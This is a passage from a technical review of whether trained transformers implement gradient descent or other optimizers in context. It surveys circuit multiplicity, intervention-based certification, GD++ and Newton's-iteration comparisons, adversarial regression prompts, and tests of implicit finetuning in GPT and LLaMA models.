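The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

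XOR is an extreme case because two bits have only four combinations, which put few constraints on an explanation. A regression prompt can contain any numbers, so an observer has many more ways to catch a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

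A simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how several circuits can pass the usual test of matching the network's output. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, but intervening on the nodes shows that both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the full network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so the correct description has to include both nodes.

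In pretrained language models, different circuits can be different descriptions of one computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers used an automated method that removes connections between components if doing so barely changes the output, and they repeated it with common and rare words.

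The resulting circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of similar frequency shared, on average, only 38.5% of their combined connections. But the differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range. To test whether their method could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied it to six small transformers they had trained, which used different components for two rules, and it detected the difference. The tests on Pythia could still have missed very small effects, or differences finer than connections between components.

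Other studies have found differences that matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two standard ways of switching off neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their activity with activity from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are equivalent.

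To ask whether a network runs gradient descent, we also have to choose a level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that we have to fix the variables of an interpretation before comparing two networks. Otherwise, any two networks that compute the same function count as having the same interpretation.

Whether two constructions for gradient descent run the same algorithm depends on which variables we count. Proposition 1 and the construction by Bai and colleagues can run the same algorithm if the only variable is the prediction after each step, but not if the variables include stored coefficients, which only the second construction has. An observer who looked for stored coefficients in a network built like Proposition 1 would find none, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't run gradient descent.

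### What interventions can certify

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that networks with the same behavior can differ internally. But they argue that experiments can still establish specific claims about a network's mechanism. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a sequence one bit at a time and track the parity of the bits so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

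To find the units that carried this information, they ran a network on one sequence, replaced the activity of some units with their activity from a second sequence, and checked which sequence the final answer matched. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of units whose replacement made the answer match the second sequence more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

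Their theory specifies when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism and gives a minimum cost. Let D be the information that each observation provides, on average, for distinguishing the actual network from the hardest alternative for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of observations is enough. If it is positive, establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α takes an average of at least

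ln(1/α) / D

observations. For an error probability of 5%, the numerator is about 3.

The two-algorithm example shows how D depends on the choice of experiment. Suppose we want to establish that a network takes one gradient step, and the only alternative is least squares. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the predictions are always equal, so D is zero. With the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the query (0, 1), the predictions differ by 2. If each answer had random noise with a standard deviation of 10, D would be 2²/(2 × 10²) = 0.02, and we would need at least 150 prompts on average, whereas one prompt would be enough without noise.

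Recording a network's internal activity can make D positive when outputs alone leave it at zero. He, Wu and colleagues built a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that give identical outputs at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They then applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a certain kind of question in more than 90% of cases. Before each test, they recorded the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. Models with the same behavior again differed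 internally. For recalling a country's capital, the smallest sufficient set had two heads in one model and three in two others from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

One working example is enough to show that some small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

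A claim about gradient descent could take a similar form, though He, Wu and colleagues did not test whether any network runs it. In the worked example with its original learning rate of 1, the first layer leaves targets of 1 and −0.5, and the second layer raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. If we change the target of 1 to 3 between the layers, gradient descent would give a final prediction of 1.75. A network that had already finished its calculation and no longer used the targets would still predict 0.75. Repeating this test on many prompts could certify that, in more than a chosen share of cases, the network's second step responds to the remaining errors as gradient descent would.

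That claim is narrower than saying the network runs gradient descent, because any other algorithm that uses the remaining errors in the same way would also pass the test. Ruling out a known alternative requires an experiment in which it and gradient descent would produce different results. Ruling out all alternatives is more like showing that no smaller set of heads is sufficient, since both require ruling out every candidate, but nobody has a complete list of the candidate algorithms.

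## Experiments on small networks trained for regression

The theorems don't establish whether ordinary training from a random start reaches the weights of Proposition 1, and they establish little about what deep networks learn. Researchers have studied both questions by training small transformers on regression prompts and comparing them with known algorithms. A single trained linear-attention layer matches gradient descent very closely, but the match weakens as networks become deeper or more like standard transformers.

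### A single linear layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear-attention layer, starting from small random weights, on prompts of ten examples. Each example paired a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1 with a single target number, given by a noiseless linear rule that was different for each prompt. They compared this layer with a second one that used the weights from Proposition 1 and so takes exactly one gradient step from zero. The construction leaves the learning rate open, so they chose the rate that gave the lowest error on 10,000 training prompts.

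They then ran both layers on 10,000 new prompts and compared their predictions and sensitivities, which measure how much a prediction changes when each number in the query changes. Each layer's prediction is a linear function of the query, so its sensitivities are the coefficients of the rule it has computed from the examples. The two layers' predictions and coefficients were almost the same.

Different algorithms can agree this closely on familiar prompts, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for scale, the trained layer's matrix products looked just like the construction's. A layer that used the average of the two sets of products had the same error as the two original layers. If the original layers had solved the task differently, averaging their products would probably have made the predictions worse.

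The next test changed the range of the inputs and the size of the rules' coefficients. The errors of the two layers rose and fell together. Both layers did badly on inputs from a much wider range, because a learning rate that suits small inputs is too large for big ones. This shared failure is better evidence of gradient descent than shared success, since an exact least-squares solver would have stayed accurate on the wider range.

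The last test applied each layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Each layer quickly diverged. With every update reduced by a quarter, both layers lowered the error steadily over 50 applications, at the same rate.

In the experiment, this network reached the gradient-step solution under conditions the theorems don't cover, namely an ordinary random start, a standard optimizer and a different input distribution. But a single linear layer can do little else that is useful, so the result doesn't show that training tends to produce gradient descent in networks that could learn other useful solutions.

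The match with gradient descent is weaker even for a single layer when it uses standard components. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not get its error as low as a gradient step does. A second head closed much, but not all, of the gap. Adding layer normalization also raised the error and reduced the agreement with gradient descent.

Another experiment used a nonlinear task, in which each prompt contained ten points from a different sine wave. An MLP turned each point into a list of features, which an attention layer then used to predict. The comparison network had the same kind of MLP, followed by an actual gradient step on its output layer. Both networks started training from the same MLP weights. After training, their curves were nearly the same both before and after the update. This supports Proposition 2 for a small network, although the shared initial weights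 made it more likely that the two networks would learn similar features.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Stacking K copies of the construction gives K gradient steps. Trained networks with K linear-attention layers usually do better than K steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a looped network that applied one layer twice. Early in training, its inferred coefficients resembled those from two gradient steps. As training continued, its error fell below that of plain gradient descent and the resemblance weakened.

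To explain the difference, they introduced a variant of gradient descent called GD++. Each layer still takes a gradient step by updating the targets, but it also changes every input, including the query:

x → x − γ Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The number γ controls the size of the change. The same attention head can make both updates, because it already computes the inner products in this formula.

The change spreads the inputs more evenly across directions. Let λ be the sum of the squared example inputs along one of their principal directions. GD++ replaces λ with λ(1 − γλ)². Suppose λ is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate that removes all the error in the first direction in one gradient step, the same step removes only a quarter of the error in the second. If γ = 0.15, GD++ changes the two values to 0.64 and 0.72. A step that removes all the error in the second direction now also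 removes 89% of the error in the first, so the next gradient step is much more effective.

Changing the inputs doesn't help a single-layer network, because no later step uses the changed inputs, so plain gradient descent is enough to describe it. GD++ resembles the critical point that Ahn and colleagues found for deeper linear networks.

With its learning rate and γ tuned, GD++ matched the looped network's error and inferred coefficients, and the two responded similarly to shifted inputs. Averaging the trained weights with weights constructed to implement GD++ also did not reduce accuracy.

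The evidence was less complete for a network with five separate layers. GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all, to match the trained network's predictions almost perfectly on ordinary prompts. But averaging the weights now raised the error, except in some training runs, and the match was worse on inputs far from the training range. The researchers suspected that their correction for scale was too simple, since layers can compensate for each other's scaling. That is plausible, but it leaves the case for GD++ at this depth dependent mostly on the match in predictions.

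### Whether GD++ fits too easily

The researchers introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to match the trained networks, and GD++ has more adjustable parameters. Extra parameters generally make agreement easier, so near-perfect agreement at five layers is weaker evidence than near-perfect agreement at one.

These ten parameters can explain only a limited amount because they are the same for every prompt and can't be adjusted to fit individual predictions. They have to work for thousands of different rules and sets of inputs.

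Von Oswald and colleagues also have evidence that γ describes something in the network. They read its value from the weights of looped two-layer networks. For prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, the values were 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. They also calculated which γ would make the inputs most even, using only the range of λ in the data. The calculated values were close to those in the weights, though slightly larger. The agreement is hard to dismiss as overfitting because the calculation didn't use the network's predictions.

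This check covers only the looped two-layer network, where the evidence for GD++ is nearly as strong as that for plain gradient descent in a single layer. GD++ also describes the behavior of the network with five separate layers well, but no working comparison has yet shown that its weights implement GD++.

### Gradient descent or Newton's iteration

Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best matches a trained transformer depends on the network's size. Their smallest networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, and larger ones were closer to ridge regression or least squares. When the targets were noisy, the large networks resembled ridge regression with a penalty suited to the noise. There may therefore be no single algorithm that transformers learn, even for linear regression.

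To study how predictions develop inside a network, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on the same kind of prompts that Garg and colleagues used. They then froze its weights and trained a separate readout for each layer to predict the answer from that layer's activations. This gave them twelve predictions for every query, which generally improved from layer to layer.

They recorded the errors of the network and an algorithm as the number of examples in a prompt grew, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of errors. For each layer, they found the number of algorithm steps that matched it best. From layer 3 to layer 9, the best match with Newton's iteration advanced by about three iterations per layer. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and a few layers made as much progress as hundreds of those steps.

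The rate of progress distinguishes Newton's iteration from gradient descent more clearly than the overall similarity scores do. The transformer scored 0.991 with Newton's iteration and 0.957 with gradient descent. The scores are close because both methods approach the least-squares answer if they run long enough.

The transformer's similarity to online gradient descent was only 0.806. The masked version of Proposition 1 converges to online gradient descent, but the trained network, which also had a causal mask, was evidently doing something else. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.954 with online gradient descent and 0.920 with Newton's iteration. The measure can therefore detect differences between learning methods.

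Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the difference in variance. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps, far more than a 12-layer network could perform at one step per layer.

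These results make it very unlikely that this network runs plain gradient descent at one step per layer. They are weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular, because another fast method, BFGS, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss. The trained readouts add some uncertainty, since later layers may not use the information that a readout can extract from an earlier one.

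GD++ is much closer to Newton's iteration than its name suggests. Both methods, like plain gradient descent, compute coefficients from powers of the matrix S, and higher powers allow a better approximation to its inverse. The highest power grows by one with each plain gradient step, but roughly doubles with each Newton iteration and triples with each layer of GD++. After five steps, it is 4 for plain gradient descent and 63 for Newton's iteration, and working through the formula for GD++ gives 120 after five layers.

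The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Fu and colleagues argue against plain gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues had also found inadequate for deeper networks. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues add that other researchers have since shown that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration. Whether to call such a method gradient descent is partly a matter of terminology.

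### Closed-form solutions in two layers

A network might also skip the iterations and compute the least-squares formula directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, July 2026) tested this on a transformer with two linear-attention layers and layer normalization. Each prompt contained 50 noisy points near a straight line, and the training targets were the least-squares predictions.

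In the hand-written version, the second layer's normalization divides by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara therefore measured how closely the factor by which the trained network's normalization scales its input correlates with one over the variance across prompts. The correlation would be close to 1 if the trained network used the same method.

In the July experiment, the correlation was above 0.9 in two of ten training runs. The run with the lowest error had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably computed its answer in some other way. In November, Hagiwara repeated the experiment with a mask that separates the examples from the query. Two of ten runs again had correlations above 0.9, including the run with the lowest error, at 0.97.

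Hagiwara examined that run more closely and found that a combination of the terms in the least-squares formula reproduced the network's output almost perfectly, with coefficients within 0.3% of the expected values. This fit is weak evidence about the network's method, because the network had learned to copy least-squares answers with an average squared error of 0.000058. The correlation with the normalization is better evidence because it concerns a step inside the network.

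Even in this run, the network did not implement the construction exactly. In the construction, the whole prediction comes from the final activations at the query's position, but in the trained network that position supplied only the slope of the line, and the activations at the other 50 positions corrected its height. Hagiwara attributes the difference to the many ways of writing the same computation.

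The case against the trained network using gradient descent relies on its number of layers. With the best learning rate that Hagiwara tried, the error was 0.043 after one gradient step and 0.000061 after four, about the same as the trained network's. A two-layer network seems too shallow for four steps. Hagiwara's construction in the July paper needed three layers to take two steps, and Hagiwara suggested that two layers may not be enough to compete.

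That argument is suggestive but not a proof, since a more efficient construction might exist. Layer normalization could also help a network take larger or better-adjusted steps. The task also doesn't require exact division. With 50 inputs from a standard normal distribution, the variance within a prompt is usually between 0.8 and 1.2, so a network could approximate one over the variance without dividing by it. This may be why some runs had errors below 0.0001 with correlations under 0.5.

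| Source | Trained network | Closest algorithm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | One linear-attention layer | One gradient step | Predictions, weights and shifted inputs |
| von Oswald and colleagues | Two looped linear layers | GD++ | The same tests, and γ read from the weights |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Transformers of several sizes | Gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, depending on size | Predictions |
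| Fu and colleagues | 12 softmax layers | Newton's iteration or another second-order method | Progress from layer to layer |
| Hagiwara | Two linear layers with layer normalization | Least-squares formula, in two of ten runs | The scaling inside the normalization |

### Changing the scale of the targets

Changing the inputs can make the candidate algorithms themselves perform poorly. Gradient descent may then need a smaller learning rate, and Newton's iteration may need a different first guess. A trained network might therefore run either algorithm and still do badly on such prompts.

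Changing the targets is a cleaner test because gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's iteration, ridge regression and least squares all give predictions that are linear in the targets. If every target in a prompt becomes ten times larger, the prediction and its error also become ten times larger, and the squared error grows by a factor of 100. This is true for any fixed learning rate and any number of steps.

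Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran this test on a 12-layer softmax transformer. Each prompt had 20 noiseless examples with five numbers per input. When the researchers made the rules' coefficients, and therefore the targets, ten times larger, the network's squared error rose by a factor of about 100 million. The change of scale alone would account for a factor of 100. The errors of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at about the same order of magnitude.

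The result is evidence that none of the compared algorithms exactly describes that network over this wider range. The network could still implement an approximate version of one that works only for targets of familiar size. Its predictions could then still improve from layer to layer on ordinary prompts, as they did in the network of Fu and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also measured how accurate transformers become with more layers. At first, the error fell faster than it would under gradient descent, in line with the results of Fu and colleagues. It then leveled off, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the deepest networks had a squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until it was almost a million times more accurate than the transformers, close to the limit set by 32-bit arithmetic.

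One study attributes part of transformers' imprecision to multiplication, which gradient descent needs at every step. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with squared errors below 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer reached only about 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. The study also proves that one softmax attention head can't exactly square every possible input. Linear attention can multiply exactly, which may help explain why linear networks match gradient descent much more closely.

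Liu and colleagues wrote weights that let a network built only from additions and multiplications implement gradient descent with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. Standard training of such networks stopped at around 10⁻⁵, so exact multiplication was not enough for training to reach that precision. The main obstacle was random noise from estimating the training gradient on small batches.

A training method that reduced this noise let three-layer networks learn a single gradient step almost exactly, and applying them repeatedly gave errors of about 10⁻¹³. But the networks learned from the correct results of gradient steps. The researchers did not get a network to learn the whole algorithm at this precision from regression problems alone.

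### Other changes to the prompts

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested trained transformers under several changes to the distribution of prompts. The networks failed to generalize, which is inconsistent with the view that they implement least squares.

They also found a likely sign in the residual stream of this dependence on the training data. Activations for prompts from the training distribution tended to vary mainly along the same two directions, while activations for prompts from other distributions did not. A measure of this pattern's strength was highly correlated with low error. This suggests that the network processes familiar and unfamiliar prompts differently, whereas the least-squares formula is the same for both. The correlation doesn't prove that the pattern causes good predictions.

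All the regression experiments above also draw the rules' coefficients from a distribution with mean zero, which makes zero a natural starting point for gradient descent. If the coefficients averaged 3, a good learner would start from 3.

Proposition 1 allows for this, but only if the query token starts with the initial model's prediction, with its sign reversed. Von Oswald and colleagues put a zero there. With that format, a single linear layer can't match descent from a nonzero starting point on every prompt. Suppose each input is one number, the rule is y = wx, and s is the average squared input in the prompt. Gradient descent from 3 with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the coefficient

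3 + 0.5s(w − 3)

The layer's coefficient is always s times a quantity that doesn't depend on s. By using s(0.5w + 1.5), the layer can match gradient descent when s is 1, but when s is 2 it gives w + 3 while gradient descent gives w. The close match between a trained layer and gradient descent therefore depends partly on training with rules whose average is zero. Rules with another average would require a different token format or more layers to get the same match.

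### Adversarial prompts

Another way to look for differences between methods is to search for prompts that break one and test whether they break another in the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in each prompt to force a particular wrong answer.

The first worked example shows how such an attack can distinguish between algorithms. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have targets 2 and −1, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 predicts 0.5 for the query (1, 1). An attacker who wants gradient descent to predict 10 can change the first target to 21, since (21 − 1)/2 = 10. Least squares would predict 20 from the same altered prompt. The attack would greatly increase the error of both methods, but only gradient descent would produce the attacker's intended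 answer.

Anwar and colleagues proved that changing one example can force any answer from a trained single linear layer. They used the formulas from this proof to attack standard softmax transformers trained on prompts with 40 examples and 20 numbers per input. The attacks made the transformers' predictions worse but did not produce the chosen answers. This is good evidence that the transformers do not take a single gradient step, which is unsurprising for networks with several layers.

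Attacks designed for least squares led some transformers, but not others, to make predictions similar to those of least squares. Attacks designed for transformers usually affected least squares differently, and the difference grew as the attacker's intended answer moved further from the correct one. This suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

Attacks that change only the targets suggest that the predictions of eight-layer transformers are not linear in large targets, as the experiment of Liu and colleagues also indicates. If the predictions were linear, an attacker could force any answer by changing a single target, provided that target affected the prediction at all. In these attacks, the attacker generally got the chosen answer only after changing several targets. This evidence is not conclusive, because the attacker searched for each change in small steps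 and could have missed one that worked.

Training on altered prompts made the transformers more robust. Networks trained against attacks on three examples could resist attacks on seven. Least squares is vulnerable to these attacks, so the same architecture can learn noticeably different methods from different training data.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not identify the mechanism. They compared transformers only with one gradient step and with exact least squares, so the results provide little evidence for or against GD++ or a few Newton iterations. Many of the attacks also changed the inputs, which could disrupt an optimizer whose constants suit the training data.

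### From regression prompts to sequences

In all these experiments, the prompt consists of examples and a query. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also reports experiments on sequences like those in its theorem, where a hidden linear rule turns each vector into the next, so each vector can serve as an input and the next one as its target.

These networks appear to compute in stages. An early layer copies information between neighboring positions, so that each token contains both an input and a target. Later layers then make the inputs more even, much as GD++ does, and the network finally takes a gradient step on the prediction errors so far. In support of this account, the researchers decoded the expected intermediate quantities from the activations. The trained networks could also learn from ordinary regression examples without further training.

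This makes it less likely that in-prompt optimization arises only when researchers divide the prompt into examples and queries. But the networks could not predict well without fitting a linear model, which is also true in the theorems but not in text. Like the readouts of Fu and colleagues, the decoding results can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

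### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. A single linear layer trained on zero-centered regression learns to do something very close to one step of gradient descent. Networks with more layers progress faster than plain gradient descent would with one step per layer. On prompts like those seen in training, large transformers make predictions close to those of least squares.

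The most obvious conflict is between the results of Fu et al. and those of Hill et al. and Liu et al. Fu et al. tested networks on the kind of prompts used in training, including in the experiment with uneven inputs, while the other two groups changed the prompts after training. The results are compatible, because a network can approximate a second-order method over the range it has seen and fail outside it. The failures show that the approximation is local, but not which computation produces it.

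Differences in architecture explain some of the remaining disagreement. Linear attention can compute the products in a gradient step exactly, so a trained linear layer can behave like gradient descent even on unusual inputs. Softmax transformers have to approximate these products, and training only penalizes approximation errors on numbers that appear in the training prompts. Layer normalization lets a network divide, which makes a closed-form solution easier to build. The training target can also matter, since Hagiwara trained on least-squares answers and most other researchers trained on the actual targets.

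Some disagreement may also reflect real differences between networks. Anwar and colleagues trained transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Attacks on one network usually worked on the others when the networks had three or six layers, but they worked less well as the number of layers grew. The networks were still about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. Hagiwara's ten runs also differed in how they used layer normalization. An algorithm found in one trained network may therefore be absent from another trained the same way.

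## Tests on pretrained language models, and layers that optimize by design

Results on regression networks may not carry over to language models, which are trained on ordinary text. In 2022, Dai and colleagues made the boldest claim about language models, that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicit gradient descent on their own weights. Later tests have left little support for this claim, although they don't rule out every weaker version.

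### In-context learning as implicit finetuning

The argument uses the same match between gradient descent and linear attention as Proposition 1. After gradient descent has trained a linear layer with initial weights W₀, the layer's output for a new input x is W₀x plus a linear-attention sum over the training examples, with their error signals as values. Dai and colleagues used this match to interpret attention as gradient descent. They removed the softmax from a GPT model's attention and split a head's output into one part from the query text and another from the examples. They treated the first part as W₀x and the second as the result of a weight update, and called the examples' values "meta-gradients".

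In gradient descent, the error signals come from a loss. The reversed derivation doesn't connect an attention head's values to any loss. The values are just the tokens' vectors multiplied by the value matrix, so the same rewriting works for a head with random weights. In Proposition 1, by contrast, the value matrix explicitly computes each example's error.

The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT models up to 32 examples from a classification dataset and compared the effect with that of finetuning on the same examples. The finetuning changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, one at a time, in the same order as the prompt.

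Of the questions that the smaller model answered incorrectly without examples but correctly after finetuning, it also answered 86% correctly with the examples in its prompt. Some of this overlap was likely in any case, because the prompted model answered about three quarters of all questions correctly. Finetuning also helped much less than prompting, raising the smaller model's average accuracy from 55% to 64%, while prompting raised it to just over 75%.

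They also measured how similarly prompting and finetuning changed the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. They then added momentum, a standard refinement of gradient descent, to the attention layers of a new model with 350 million parameters. Its average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they note that this change makes attention favor recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. The improvement is therefore not specific evidence for gradient descent.

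### The same scores from untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these comparisons with a transformer whose weights were random. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so any similarity it shows between prompting and finetuning can't come from a learned optimizer. Across five of the datasets, the average similarity in attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. It was 0.12 for a network with trained embeddings and normalization layers and random weights everywhere else.

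The trained model's score is lower here than in the original paper because Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. After this rescaling, some of the output without examples remains in both differences and makes them more similar. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the output without examples, would have a similarity of 0.25, which is higher than either average in the original paper. Without the rescaling, the trained model's average over all six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

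Another of the original measures compared attention weights directly, so a model could score well even if finetuning hardly changed it. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in attention weights. The trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained network scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. Only this part of the reanalysis gives the original claim some support.

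They also found a problem with the claim itself. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In finetuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all the later layers, because the error signal passes back through them. A forward pass that imitated finetuning would therefore need the results of layers that have not run yet.

Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of finetuning without this problem, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes to attention weights. These scores are still low, and they could not rule out that side effects of the variant, such as its larger gradients, explain the increases.

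Their results concern gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, while the constructions describe gradient descent on a much smaller, simple model represented in the activations. A language model could do the latter even if nothing in its forward pass resembled finetuning.

### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Shen and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient descent. They argue that experiments on regression networks support only the existence claim, about some weights, because those networks were trained and tested on the same narrow kind of task. They also concede that the universality claim, about all pretrained weights, may be too strong, and that a more reasonable version might restrict the tasks or the number of examples.

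Their main theoretical argument concerns the order of the examples. They call a learning algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if the original model, with the examples in its prompt, always gives the same output as a copy that the algorithm has updated on those examples, with only the query in its prompt. If the outputs match for every order of the examples, subtracting the equation for one order from the equation for another shows that reordering must change both outputs by the same amount.

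Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model's answers do depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. In-context learning in these models is therefore not exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent, whether on the whole network or on a small model inside it.

Shen and colleagues compared how much the order of examples affects in-context learning and finetuning. They gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in ten different orders. They also finetuned the model with ordinary gradient descent and with two common variants, SGD and Adam. The output probabilities varied significantly more across orders with in-context learning than with any of the finetuning methods.

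The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues had finetuned their models this way. The masked version of Proposition 1 also depends on the order of the examples, since it approaches online gradient descent.

The comparison with SGD and Adam partly answers this objection, but how much order matters depends on step size. Suppose a model with one coefficient, starting at zero, sees two examples that both have input 1 and have targets 0 and 2. With a learning rate of 1, each step fits the newest example exactly, so the coefficient ends at 2 or 0, depending on the order. With a learning rate of 0.1, it ends at 0.2 or 0.18. Low sensitivity to order at one learning rate therefore doesn't rule out an online method with larger steps, and the masked construction takes steps large enough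 to fit each new example exactly.

A model could also be sensitive to order because it combines approximate gradient descent with a general tendency to attend to recent tokens. For these models, the evidence is conclusive against exact batch gradient descent but much weaker against online or approximate versions.

### Comparing LLaMA with finetuned copies

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with finetuning more broadly, using AGNews, the sentiment dataset SST-2, and CB and RTE, which test whether one statement follows from another. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples in its prompt and finetuned copies of it on the same examples for up to 200 passes. In some copies, they changed only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, in case the supposed inner model was there.

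Prompted and finetuned models differed clearly on three measures: accuracy, the overlap between their ten most likely next tokens, and the probabilities they gave to the tokens they shared. The most likely tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompted model and a finetuned one.

In most settings, prompting also gave higher accuracy and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Finetuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy:

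| Dataset | Accuracy after finetuning on 8 examples | Accuracy after finetuning on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognize the task from a few examples and then use what it already knows about that task, which would explain why it needs so few. Many of these classification tasks would then require little learning from the prompt, unlike regression with a new random rule.

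A low overlap in likely tokens can't by itself show that two models learned by different algorithms. Most pairs of copies finetuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had little overlap, even though gradient descent had produced all of them.

Finetuning the transformer's own weights also differs from the update that the constructions describe. In Proposition 1, the initial linear model, W₀, is one block of the value matrix, which is a reason to try finetuning that matrix. But finetuning LLaMA's whole value matrix for next-token prediction changes much more than such a block and minimizes a different loss.

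Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights for an inner model. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against implicit finetuning, but much weaker evidence about whether a language model runs gradient descent on a small model in its activations.

### Sparse weights and low-rank weights

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those in Proposition 1. If inputs and targets each had 4,096 entries, the width of LLaMA's token vectors, more than 99.99% of the entries in the proposition's key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in its value matrix. Shen and colleagues found that a far smaller share of LLaMA's weights were close to zero.

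This shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the hand-written matrices in their original form, but an equivalent layer could have no zeros at all. The number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which we write the vectors. For example, this matrix keeps the first of two entries and removes the second:

(1, 0)
(0, 0)

If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes

(½, ½)
(½, ½)

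A linear-attention network computes the same function if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is rotated in the same way. The rotation reduces the share of entries that are zero from three quarters to none. Nothing in ordinary training favors lining up the inputs and targets with individual coordinates, as a person would when writing weights by hand.

Rank doesn't depend on the coordinates, so a test of rank would avoid the problem with counting zeros. Both matrices above have rank one, because each sends every vector to a multiple of a single vector. But low rank would not be a sign of gradient descent either. Each attention head in LLaMA-7B uses keys and queries with 128 entries, so the product of its key and query matrices has a rank of at most 128, whatever the head computes. A useful test would also have to identify which directions carry inputs, targets and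 errors, and check that the head combines them as a gradient step would.

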